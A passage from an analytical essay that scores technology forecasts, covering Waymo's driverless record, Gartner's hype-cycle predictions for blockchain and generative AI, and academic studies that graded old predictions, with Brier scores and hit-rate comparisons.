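Before about 2023, the main problem was that the cars could not yet drive safely enough without someone in them. Companies already had money, willing cities and plenty of publicity. There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars can. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026 and about 3 crashes with serious injuries, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo chose the method, and its benchmark leaves out freeways, but it publishes the list of crashes so that others can check. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to the 82 percent that Waymo gives for injury crashes. The two results aren't fully independent, since both use the same federal crash reports and Waymo's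 own mileage.

The freeway pause and the power cut show that self-driving capability is still incomplete. When Brooks wrote in January 2026, Waymo had not promised service in any city with regular heavy snow. It has since opened in Denver, where this winter will test its cars in snow.

Since 2024, deployment has lagged behind the technology. The executives of 2017 were too optimistic about both, assuming that a working car was close and that everything else would follow quickly. Brooks predicted that a working car would arrive years later than it did, but he was mostly right about how slowly it would spread. Waymo would have to drive about 160 times as much as it did in the spring of 2026 for driverless cars to cover 1 percent of American miles. If Waymo doubled its mileage every 15 months, roughly its recent pace, it would get there in about nine years, around 2035, twenty years after Gartner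 placed the technology at the peak of its hype cycle.

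## Blockchain: predictions and outcomes

Gartner put blockchain at the peak of its emerging-technologies chart in August 2016, a year after it put self-driving cars there. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which add entries in linked blocks so that no single participant can change an old entry. Consultants and software vendors told firms that such ledgers would let them trade with strangers without paying a bank or registry to vouch for either side. Furlonger and Uzureau (2022), both Gartner analysts, give the example of a house sale without an estate agent or title company.

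### Gartner's labels from 2016 to 2024

Brave New Coin's *Gartner puts Blockchain at the Peak of Inflated Expectations* (2016) reported that Gartner expected blockchain to reach mainstream adoption in 5 to 10 years, that is, between August 2021 and August 2026. By 2017 blockchain was heading for the trough, according to City A.M.'s *Gartner Hype Cycle 2017* (2017). In August 2018 Gartner (2018) again expected it to mature in 5 to 10 years, which moved the latest date from August 2026 to August 2028. City A.M.'s *Flying cars, AI and blockchain* (2018) noted that the same chart put autonomous driving more than a decade away, so clients could expect blockchain to arrive first.

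In October 2019, as blockchain was sliding into the trough, Gartner (2019) predicted that the market would begin to climb out by 2021 and that blockchain platforms would be scalable and able to work with one another by 2023. It also said that blockchain would not be fully scalable until 2028, a date that is hard to reconcile with the 2016 label.

Gartner's later charts are evidence against the 2023 prediction. In Gartner's *Metaverse, Web3 and Crypto* (2022), the analyst Avivah Litan still listed poor interoperability among the obstacles to business use of some blockchain products. In 2024, Gartner put interoperability two to five years from mainstream use. The prediction about the trough did better, at least in Gartner's assessment of its own forecast. In March 2022, Furlonger and Uzureau wrote that blockchain was "clearly heading out" of the trough and that "now is the time to act", but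 one of the projects they cited as progress closed less than nine months later.

Gartner also has specialist charts that track the uses of blockchain separately. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value fixed, usually at one dollar. Tokenisation means recording ownership of an asset, such as a share in a fund, as a token on a blockchain. The labels below come from iTnews' *Web3 applications moving steadily in the hype cycle* (2022) and Ledger Insights' *Gartner blockchain hype cycle* (2024).

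| Entry | Label of August 2022 | Label of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies | Less than 2 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Stablecoins | Less than 2 years | Less than 2 years |
| Blockchain wallets | Less than 2 years | Less than 2 years |
| Tokenisation | 5 to 10 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Interoperability | 5 to 10 years | 2 to 5 years |

If the 2022 labels had been right, cryptocurrencies, stablecoins and wallets would all have been mainstream by August 2024. Weeks before that date, Gartner still placed all three short of the plateau, and it had moved cryptocurrencies further away. It brought forward its earliest date for tokenisation from August 2027 to July 2026.

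### Companies that tried it

In June 2019 Gartner (2019) reported that 11 percent of more than 3,000 chief information officers had deployed blockchain or planned to do so soon. Most projects never got past the first experiments. In September, Gartner (2019) reported from the same survey that 60 percent expected some adoption within three years. Furlonger and Uzureau later wrote that, on average, 45 percent of chief information officers had no interest in blockchain between 2016 and 2021. Because 60 and 45 percent add up to more than 100, either interest was higher than average in 2019 or some executives expected to adopt a technology that didn't interest them. Near the end of the three years, Litan said that no "killer apps" had caught on in companies.

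Surveys by the consulting firm Deloitte were more optimistic. Deloitte (2018) found that 39 percent of executives thought blockchain was overhyped. In the United States the share had risen from 34 percent in 2016 to 44 percent, which Deloitte took as a sign that pragmatists were replacing enthusiasts. Deloitte's *2020 Global Blockchain Survey* (2020) concluded that business leaders now saw the technology as integral to innovation. Even so, two of the best-known blockchain projects ended within two weeks of each other in November 2022.

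TradeLens was a platform for sharing shipping documents, built by IBM and a division of the shipping company Maersk. By mid-2019 five of the six largest ocean carriers used it, covering more than half of the world's container volume, according to ABI Research. Furlonger and Uzureau cited its 700 million shipping events a year as evidence that blockchain was taking off. Maersk (2022) announced on 29 November that TradeLens would close, saying the platform worked but had never won "full global industry collaboration" and was not commercially viable. Measured by container volume, TradeLens in 2019 was well past the 30 percent at which Linden and Fenn start the plateau. Signing up carriers was evidently much easier than getting the whole industry to pay for the service.

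The Australian stock exchange, ASX, planned to replace CHESS, the system that settles its share trades, with a blockchain-based one from Digital Asset (iTnews, *ASX axes blockchain-based core replacement*). After several delays, ASX hired the consulting firm Accenture to review the work. Accenture estimated that the software was 63 percent complete, with no certain finishing date, and criticized its complexity and how ASX and Digital Asset worked together. On 17 November 2022, ASX paused the project and wrote off 245 to 255 million Australian dollars (ASX, 2022). It also said that the old CHESS was stable and performing well, which helps to explain why a blockchain was hard to justify. Deutsche Börse and Switzerland's SIX Digital Exchange do use blockchain technology, though for less complex tasks, according to Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?*

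TradeLens and the ASX system are two famous failures, and a fair count would have to include all the projects running in, say, 2019. In mid-2019, Gartner predicted that by 2021, 90 percent of current corporate blockchain platforms "will require replacement within 18 months" to stay competitive and secure (Gartner 2019). This was a useful warning to buyers, but it is hard to score. Both systems closed in time if the 18 months run from the end of 2021, but a few months too late if they run from the start of that year. It also isn't clear that closing a platform counts as replacing it, and a company that kept an old platform for years might still have needed a new one to stay competitive and secure.

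Self-driving technology arrived later than predicted, whereas TradeLens had a working product by 2019 but demand for its promised use did not follow.

### Business value

Gartner's largest prediction, in the same mid-2019 release, was that the "business value added by blockchain" would grow to slightly more than $176 billion by 2025 and exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030. In October, Gartner (2019) repeated the $3.1 trillion figure but said that half of it would come by 2025. That half is $1.55 trillion, almost nine times the earlier forecast for that year.

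Treating one figure as a yearly amount and the other as a running total would not fully explain the gap between them. Even if blockchain had added 176 billion dollars in every year from 2019 to 2025, the total would be only 1.23 trillion.

Neither release explains how to measure business value, and there is no agreed way to do it. Suppose a company replaces paper forms with a blockchain and saves ten million dollars a year before running costs, when an ordinary shared database would have saved nine million. The value added by blockchain could be counted as ten million or, compared with the database, one million. If the blockchain also cost two million more a year to run than the database, the second figure would become a loss of one million. Any estimate also depends on whether it includes cryptocurrencies, where many traders' gains are other traders' losses.

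Whether the 2025 forecast of 176 billion dollars came true depends on what counts as business value. Furlonger and Uzureau put the cryptocurrency market at about 2 trillion dollars in March 2022, so if market value counts, the forecast was exceeded more than tenfold three years early. Counting only companies' savings over the next best software would probably give a small fraction of 176 billion. Statistical offices don't collect either figure as "business value", so the 2030 forecast will be just as hard to score unless Gartner publishes a method. A forecast that iTnews reported in 2022, that 25 percent of enterprises would use decentralised applications with customers or partners by 2024, is better because a survey could have tested it.

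### A tenth of world GDP

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when they expected 21 events to happen. *Deep Shift* (2015) reports 816 responses. One event was that 10 percent of world GDP would be "stored on blockchain technology", and 57.9 percent expected this by 2025. The average expected date, which leaves out everyone who answered "never", was 2027. It was later than most respondents' answers because the late answers pulled it up.

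GDP is a year's output, so it can't literally be stored, but a worked example from the World Economic Forum makes the forecast possible to score. The Forum divided the total value of bitcoin, which it estimated at about $20 billion, by a world GDP of about $80 trillion and got 0.025 percent.

The same division today gives less than 2 percent. The Express Tribune's *Crypto market value plunges below $2tr* (2026) reported in early December 2026 that the value of all cryptocurrencies had fallen below 2 trillion dollars after large technology companies issued a warning about encryption, while world GDP is now above 100 trillion. Bitcoin made up about half of the cryptocurrency total, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin’s Market Value Falls to $1.002 Trillion in No. 19 Global Ranking* (2026). Adding tokenised assets would not bring the share to 10 percent, since TechTarget's *10 must-know blockchain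 trends for 2026 and beyond* puts them at "many billions".

The event therefore did not happen by 2025, and it almost certainly will not happen by 2027. The 57.9 percent, taken as a probability for 2025, has a Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent. The respondents were right that the share would grow a lot, by up to 80 times on the World Economic Forum's figures, but their forecast required it to grow 400 times. They were even more wrong about driverless cars, which 78 percent expected to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads by 2025.

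Market value is a clear measure, but it tracks use poorly. Stablecoins were worth more than 305 billion dollars in September 2026, about 11 percent of the crypto market, according to EconoTimes' *Stablecoins Exceed $305 Billion* (2026). That implies a total of about 2.8 trillion dollars, so the market lost more than a quarter of its value in about three months, though it is very unlikely that a quarter of the users left.

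### Whether stablecoins vindicate the charts

In 2022 Litan wrote that cryptocurrency trading was blockchain's only killer use so far, according to Ledger Insights' *Gartner blockchain hype cycle*. Stablecoins are now the strongest candidate for another, although their supply has shrunk in 2026, as CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026) reported. Supply was 289 billion dollars on 12 November, close to its level in September 2025, after the steepest 30-day fall since May 2022, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026). Use seems to have held up better. By 27 November supply was down to 284 billion dollars, but the number of addresses active each month had risen by 8.6 percent to 63.9 million, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62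 Billion* (2026).

Gartner's 2024 label implied that stablecoins would mature by July 2026. Ledger Insights explains that Gartner meant mainstream use by consumers. The label was wrong by that test, because even if every active address belonged to a different person, less than 1 percent of the world's population would be using stablecoins. It might be right for a narrower audience, such as people who trade cryptocurrencies.

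The older charts were arguably roughly right but a few years early. In October 2019 Gartner expected start-ups with products built entirely on blockchains to gain momentum in the early 2020s, "with more scale apparent after 2025", and stablecoins and tokenised funds fit that description fairly well. Waliczek (2026), who works on digital assets at the World Economic Forum, writes that companies are moving from experiments to full deployment. But Deloitte said much the same in 2020, so such statements are weak evidence without figures.

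The stronger argument is that the growth of stablecoins does not vindicate Gartner's 2016 label for blockchain, a technology that was supposed to change business in general. Gartner's analysts promised companies a way to do without trusted intermediaries, and in September 2019 they said that most industries would see no real value from blockchain without decentralisation. But stablecoin holders have to trust the issuer to keep the coin worth a dollar, and two issuers' coins make up about 85 percent of the dollar stablecoin market. The growth of stablecoins is also evidence about a different label, because Gartner has tracked cryptocurrencies and blockchain separately since at least 2016, when Bitcoin was already in the trough and blockchain was at the peak.

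Gerard complains that blockchain's supporters use the hype cycle to excuse failure, because a technology in the trough seems certain to recover, even though they have no evidence at that point that it will. He also wrote that blockchain had shown no prospect of real-world use in ten years, which now looks too harsh, given the tens of millions of active stablecoin addresses. But his warning still applies, because supporters can wait until some blockchain product does well and call that the recovery. Gartner (2025) featured "programmable money" in its list of emerging technologies. Companies would use it to trade with machine customers, and it can rely on blockchain tokens. Anyone scoring the charts will have to decide whether it is a new technology or the 2016 entry under a new name.

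## Generative AI on the maturity charts

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, was on the early slope of Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2020 and 2021, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Gartner left it off the August 2022 chart, which featured the metaverse and NFTs, blockchain tokens that record who owns a digital item. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, and in 2023 Gartner put generative AI at the peak.

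Gartner's separate chart for AI included generative AI in 2022, but only in a list. *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle* (Wiles, 2022) reported that Gartner told clients to pay particular attention to composite AI (which combines several AI techniques), decision intelligence and edge AI, which it expected to become mainstream in two to five years. The article came out eleven weeks before ChatGPT. Clients got little warning of the technology that mattered most, as had happened with tablets and smartphones.

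### Phases and labels since 2022

| Year | Generative AI | Time to plateau | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | On the AI chart only | Not highlighted | Not highlighted |
| 2023 | Peak | 2 to 5 years | Multi-agent systems listed |
| 2024 | Just past the peak | 2 to 10 years, for the whole emerging-technologies chart | Autonomous agents listed |
| 2025 | Trough | 2 to 5 years | Peak |
| 2026 | Trough, with its applications on the slope | "Soon", for applications | Peak |

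AI agents are programs that act towards a goal, such as fixing a fault in software, with little supervision. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that Gartner (2025) put them at the peak in the same year that generative AI reached the trough. JikGuard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report* is the source for generative AI's 2025 position.

In August 2023, Gartner's label of "2 to 5 years" meant that generative AI would become mainstream between August 2025 and August 2028. Its June 2025 AI chart used the same label, which by then meant June 2027 to June 2030. The forecast had slipped by almost two years.

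Gartner also described its 2023 forecast in two ways. Gartner (2023) announced that generative AI would reach "transformational benefit within two to five years". A day later Perri (2023), in *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2023 Gartner Hype Cycle*, gave the same period for mainstream adoption. Gartner analyst Afraz Jaffri supported the second reading in MarTech's *What does the future hold for genAI*. He said the estimate referred to real adoption at all levels of organizations, mostly through features in packaged software, and that the productivity gains would take longer to understand.

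If the label was about adoption, it has probably come true already. Hwang, summarizing a May 2026 report in The Register for the Korean outlet Digital Today, wrote that Gartner had placed applications such as coding assistants and video generators on the slope of enlightenment. Hwang also wrote that more than half of the target markets had adopted the technology, and Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau at about 30 percent adoption. Yet Gartner judged that none of the 30 technologies on its 2026 generative AI chart had reached the plateau, which by Hwang's account requires two or three generations of products and proven practical benefits.

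If Gartner's 2023 label for generative AI referred to adoption, it proved right within three years. Reading the label as an 80 percent chance gives it a Brier score of 0.04. If it referred to proven benefits, the forecast period doesn't end until August 2028.

In 2026 Gartner placed AI in general and particular kinds of AI in different phases. In January its analyst John-David Lovelock said AI would be in the trough throughout 2026. In July Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) described large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, as the most mature technology on the chart and expected virtual assistants to reach the plateau soon. It placed agents built on large language models at the peak.

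Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) reported that AI had "hit rock bottom" on the hype cycle, but Gartner had put only cloud AI services there. Generative AI was just approaching the edge of the trough, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024).

### Use, spending and capability during the trough

ChatGPT's weekly users quadrupled while generative AI's position on the chart fell. OpenAI reported about 200 million weekly users in August 2024, when generative AI was moving down from the peak, and about 800 million in October 2025, when it was in the trough.

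National surveys show a slower rise. Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which began with *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that about 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024 and about 55 percent a year later. Use at work rose only from 33 to 37 percent, so most of the growth came from people using it in their own time, and an employer could easily have seen little change.

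They also compared generative AI with earlier technologies. About 20 percent of people used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, and about 30 percent used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. Generative AI was at 55 percent a little under three years after ChatGPT launched. The comparison somewhat favors generative AI, because a PC cost thousands of dollars and anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. It also depends on the starting dates, since hobbyists were buying personal computers in the 1970s and Gartner had charted generative AI two years before ChatGPT. Even counting from 2020, though, generative AI took five years to pass half of working-age adults, which is fast for any technology.

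In January, Gartner (2026) forecast that global AI spending would rise 44 percent in 2026 to 2.52 trillion dollars, in the same release that placed AI in the trough for the whole year. Gartner (2026) raised the forecast to 2.59 trillion in May. Kitson (2026) reported in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* that it had reached 2.7 trillion by September.

Much of that total is poor evidence of use. Infrastructure made up 54 percent of the January forecast, and technology companies are building much of it for customers they expect to have later. Spending on the models themselves is better evidence, because customers pay for it. Gartner (2026) expected spending on generative AI models to grow by 117 percent in 2026. Its published totals imply growth from about $13 billion to about $28 billion. The 2026 figure is only about 1 percent of all AI spending. The year has not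 ended, but Gartner raised these forecasts as it went on.

Models also kept getting more capable. In August 2024, Gartner's Arun Chandrasekaran said that current models "lack agency" and that agents would develop gradually (Gartner, 2024). METR, a research group, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially, including during the trough years. In October 2026, Gartner wrote that concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money (Gartner, 2026).

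The phase was therefore a bad guide to all three. Use of generative AI grew, but a buyer who knew only that the technology had entered the trough in 2025, and who applied The Economist's estimate that six in ten such technologies had not risen again, might have expected use to stall.

Academic studies can mix up the same quantities. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* studies how people have adopted generative AI over time, but it measures the sentiment and emotion of tweets. Tweets are reasonable evidence of mood but weaker evidence of use. Someone who complains about a chatbot may still use it every day, and perhaps complains more because of that.

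### Small returns for firms

Gartner could fairly reply that the trough describes expectations, which none of these series measures directly. Linden and Fenn wrote in 2003 that capability often improves in the trough, so better models don't contradict the chart. Channel Dive quoted Lovelock as saying that expectations for AI "won't get lower than they are this year" and linked the difficulties to a lack of tangible returns.

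Many firms report small returns. In Gartner's 2026 survey, only 22 percent of organizations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach, and about 11 percent did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025. In 2025, only 43 percent of organizations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI, and fewer than half had formal policies for tracking who used generative AI and who was accountable for it. Gartner wrote in June 2024 that generative AI had in most cases "yet to deliver its anticipated business value", as quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*.

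The 22 percent is compatible with very wide use. A company where most employees use a chatbot, but only the customer service department has rebuilt its work around AI, would count as using AI in one survey and as failing to scale it in the other. By the second measure, AI is still short of the 30 percent that marks the plateau. A single survey also can't show whether the share is rising.

It is less clear that executives have lowered their expectations. In Gartner's survey of technology executives for 2026, 17 percent of organizations had deployed AI agents. Another 42 percent planned to do so within 12 months and 22 percent in the year after that, according to a Chinese-language guide from Gartner. Gartner called this the most aggressive adoption curve of any emerging technology in the survey. Agents run on generative AI models, so many executives disappointed by generative AI seem to have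 moved their hopes to a product built on it.

Plans like these often fall through, as the blockchain plans of 2019 did. Agents start from a higher base than blockchain, which at most 11 percent of chief information officers had deployed at the time. If the plans hold, a survey one year later should find that about 59 percent have deployed agents. In October 2026, Gartner was still quoting 17 percent as the figure for "today", at least six months after first publishing it.

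### Predictions that have come due

In mid-2024 Gartner predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025, because of poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value. (A proof of concept is a small trial that shows whether an idea can work.)

The best outside evidence suggests that the prediction came true. In an early-2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, companies reported scrapping an average of 46 percent of their AI proofs of concept before production. Gartner's prediction scores 0.04 if we read it as an 80 percent chance. But the survey covered all kinds of AI, and its results can't show whether companies dropped projects for the four reasons Gartner gave. A company might drop a trial because a better model made it pointless, which would be a sign of progress.

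The prediction was also easy to meet. Companies run trials to find out which ideas to drop, so a 30 percent failure rate would be no surprise for any new software. Judging how easy it was would require a base rate for ordinary software trials, which Gartner did not give. "At least 30 percent" is correct whether the true share is 31 or 95 percent, although a buyer would act very differently in the two cases. Gartner's October 2026 article on its AI chart includes a newer prediction about cancelled agent projects but no result for this one.

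In 2022 Gartner predicted that 30 percent of major organizations would use a "voice of society" metric by 2024 to act on social issues and judge their effect on the business. The prediction has probably failed, since the term hasn't caught on. But a looser definition that included any company that polls the public and reads the results might put the share well above 30 percent.

The two-to-five-year forecasts for the three technologies that Gartner highlighted in September 2022 run until September 2027. All three were still on the AI chart in June 2025, almost three years into that period.

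### Predictions still open

| Gartner's prediction | Deadline | What a scorer would need |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of business applications include AI agents | End of 2026 | A list of applications and a test for what counts as an agent |
| More than 40% of agentic AI projects cancelled | End of 2027 | A fixed set of projects to follow |
| At least 50% of generative AI projects over budget | Through 2028 | The original budgets |
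| More than 70% of companies' agentic AI projects fail | 2029 | A definition of failure |
| 30% of employees replaced by AI rehired | 2029 | The reason each person lost the job |
| More than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending "could be exposed to impairment" | End of 2030 | A meaning for "could be exposed" |

The first prediction, which appears in a list by the website State of AI, comes due in a few weeks. Gartner itself has complained about "agent washing", in which vendors sell older automation tools as agents. The prediction may well come true if a scorer accepts the vendors' labels, but a scorer who excludes relabelled products could find a much lower share.

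Whether Gartner's prediction about cancelled projects is right depends on which projects are counted. Suppose companies start 100 agent projects in the first half of 2025 and another 300 over the next two years, and by the end of 2027 they have cancelled 45 from each group. The cancellation rate is 45 percent for the early group, which is above Gartner's threshold, but 22.5 percent for all 400, which is below it. Later projects have had less time to fail, so a boom in new projects just before the deadline would lower the overall rate.

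Two of the predictions are conditional. Gartner (2026) expects the rehiring "if organizations don’t overhaul workforce planning", so if few people return, Gartner can credit better planning. The infrastructure warning applies only if AI providers keep spending at their current pace. Its wording, "could be exposed" to impairment (a write-down of an asset that has lost value), is also almost impossible to get wrong, since any investment could lose value.

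In the same release, Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centres would need 8.5 trillion dollars of revenue in total through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. This is easier to check because revenue appears in company accounts, though an auditor would still have to separate what those data centres earn from the rest of each company's business.

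## Collections of old technology predictions, scored

Many of Gartner's predictions about generative AI are still open, and Brooks's scorecard covers one forecaster. Other researchers have extracted predictions from old books and reports and marked each one right or wrong. The share that came true, or hit rate, ranges from 14 to 76 percent across these studies. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose and marked the predictions.

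### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported how eight experts from industry and universities rated the predictions on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45 percent had an average rating of "Okay" or better, which Albright counted as accurate. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best rated, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst.

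When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80 percent of the predictions on computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. He suggested that sustained trends in the capability and cost of computers were already visible in 1967.

Kahn and Wiener also gave a rare indication of how confident they were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) considers two readings: Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, or they gave most of them a "great likelihood" that might be as low as 65 percent. Muehlhauser preferred the first because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money,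 give or take a factor of five. That range goes up to 83 percent, so they must have thought the main 100 were even more likely.

Kahn and Wiener were overconfident whether we read their predictions as 83 percent or 65 percent likely. Since 45 of the 100 predicted innovations arrived, their Brier score would be 0.39 at 83 percent and 0.29 at 65 percent, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every innovation a 50 percent chance.

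### Which methods and horizons did best

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine traits for a link to accuracy, and only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38 percent of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, compared with 14 percent at longer ones.

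Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later led a larger study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) reports that the earlier project covered 300 technology forecasts. The new study used 16 documents from 1964 to 2000 that Open Philanthropy had picked for their rigour, and it covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Analysts at Mullins's firm found 761 forecasts clear enough to check and established the outcomes of 435, usually from at least two sources. By the same 30 percent rule, 152 of the 435 (35 percent) succeeded.

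| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Describing a trend in words | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 61 | 16% |

The gap between numerical trends and experts is unlikely to be luck, but the methods may not fully explain it. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The numerical trends came from three documents, whose hit rates were 20, 43 and 68 percent. A different RAND report might have changed the experts' hit rate considerably.

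The experts did slightly worse than the 21 percent success rate that Mullins estimated for random guessing, and the statistical test showed only that the shortfall could be chance. Their results therefore don't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find the 21 percent benchmark convincing.

Population forecasts were accurate most often (41 percent) and economic forecasts least often (19 percent, or 17 of 91). Technology forecasts were accurate 37 percent of the time.

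### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report much higher accuracy. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in or around 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists each scored only the statements in their own fields, mostly as 0 or 1, though they could give partial credit.

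The average mark was 0.76. Of the statements, 81 percent were at least half true, and 89 percent pointed to a promising line of research. Statements about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, some technologically developed country had a tested system, a product for sale or even an experimental deployment. Kott and Perconti chose this test because armies often don't field a new weapon until they need it. The test is reasonable, but it is much easier to pass than one requiring wide use. Driverless taxis, for example, would have passed once an experimental service existed, years before most people could ride in one.

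Kott and Perconti also rewrote hedged statements as definite ones. For example, "It is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" became "X will be available". This made scoring easier but removed the forecasters' doubts, so we can't tell from the results whether those doubts were justified. They also didn't count technologies that arrived without being predicted, which they call a serious omission.

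### Three science fiction writers

In 2022 the research firm Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he picked them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because their predictions were known to be good. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and left out the novels. Contractors helped with the scoring, and Arb offered readers $5 for each table cell they persuaded it to correct.

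The contractors could mark a prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. Karnofsky left the third group out of his percentages, which cover predictions at least 30 years ahead. Treating that group differently changes the results:

| Writer | Right / wrong / ambiguous | Ambiguous left out | Ambiguous as misses | Ambiguous as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
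| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"), which is the best attempt in any of these studies to allow for difficulty. Heinlein got only one of his 17 harder predictions right. But Clarke did better on his 24 harder predictions (58 percent) than on all his predictions (47 percent), which is odd if the ratings measured how hard a prediction was to get right. With so few harder predictions, Clarke may have been lucky. The raters also knew what had happened, and a prediction that came true is more likely to seem prescient.

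Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's poor, and concludes that thoughtful people can make non-obvious long-range predictions that are often right. He uses this to argue for taking forecasts of advanced AI seriously, so he had an interest in a favourable result. He also cites two assessments of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, while false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

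Scoring these collections takes weeks of work, and language models may reduce that. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a 2025 trial in which models extracted and scored the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Arb's readers had found 14 predictions. In a typical run, a model found 15, which included matches for ten of Arb's. The model gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb, and its scores were generally harsher. The model's predecessor had found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run.

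Human readers also have to decide what counts as one prediction. If three of six predictions in an article are right, and a second reader splits one of the wrong ones into three, the hit rate falls from 50 to 38 percent, even though both readers agree about what happened.

### Why the hit rates can't be compared

| Study | Predictions marked | Test of success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Experts rate it "Okay" or better on average | 45% |
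| Fye and colleagues | 300 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Karnofsky, on Arb's scoring | 389 | Right, with ambiguous cases left out | 32–47% |

The tests can give different results for the same prediction. Someone predicted in 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. Read strictly, the prediction was wrong, but it passes the 30 percent rule, which here allows an error of about eight years either way.

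Mullins checked 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* and found 12 successes, or 38 percent, compared with Albright's 45 percent for the same book. With only 32 forecasts, the gap could easily be chance, but the two methods also differ in what they count as a success. If a forecast made in 1967 gives the date 2000, the 30 percent rule accepts arrivals from 1990 to 2010. An innovation that arrived in 1975 is a miss by that rule, even though it arrived in the twentieth century.

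The score for a vague prediction depends more on how generously the scorer reads it. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The forecast did not specify what accuracy counts as reliable. Another 1964 forecast was that soldiers would have lightweight rocket weapons by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so Mullins's analysts assumed that they must be misreading the forecast. A NASA study had the best hit rate among documents with more than a few forecasts, with 19 of 28 correct, but most of its forecasts needed a moderate amount of interpretation.

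Differences in difficulty are harder to correct for. Suppose two forecasters each make ten predictions. The cautious one predicts things that informed people consider 80 percent likely, and eight happen. The bold one predicts things they consider 10 percent likely, and four happen.

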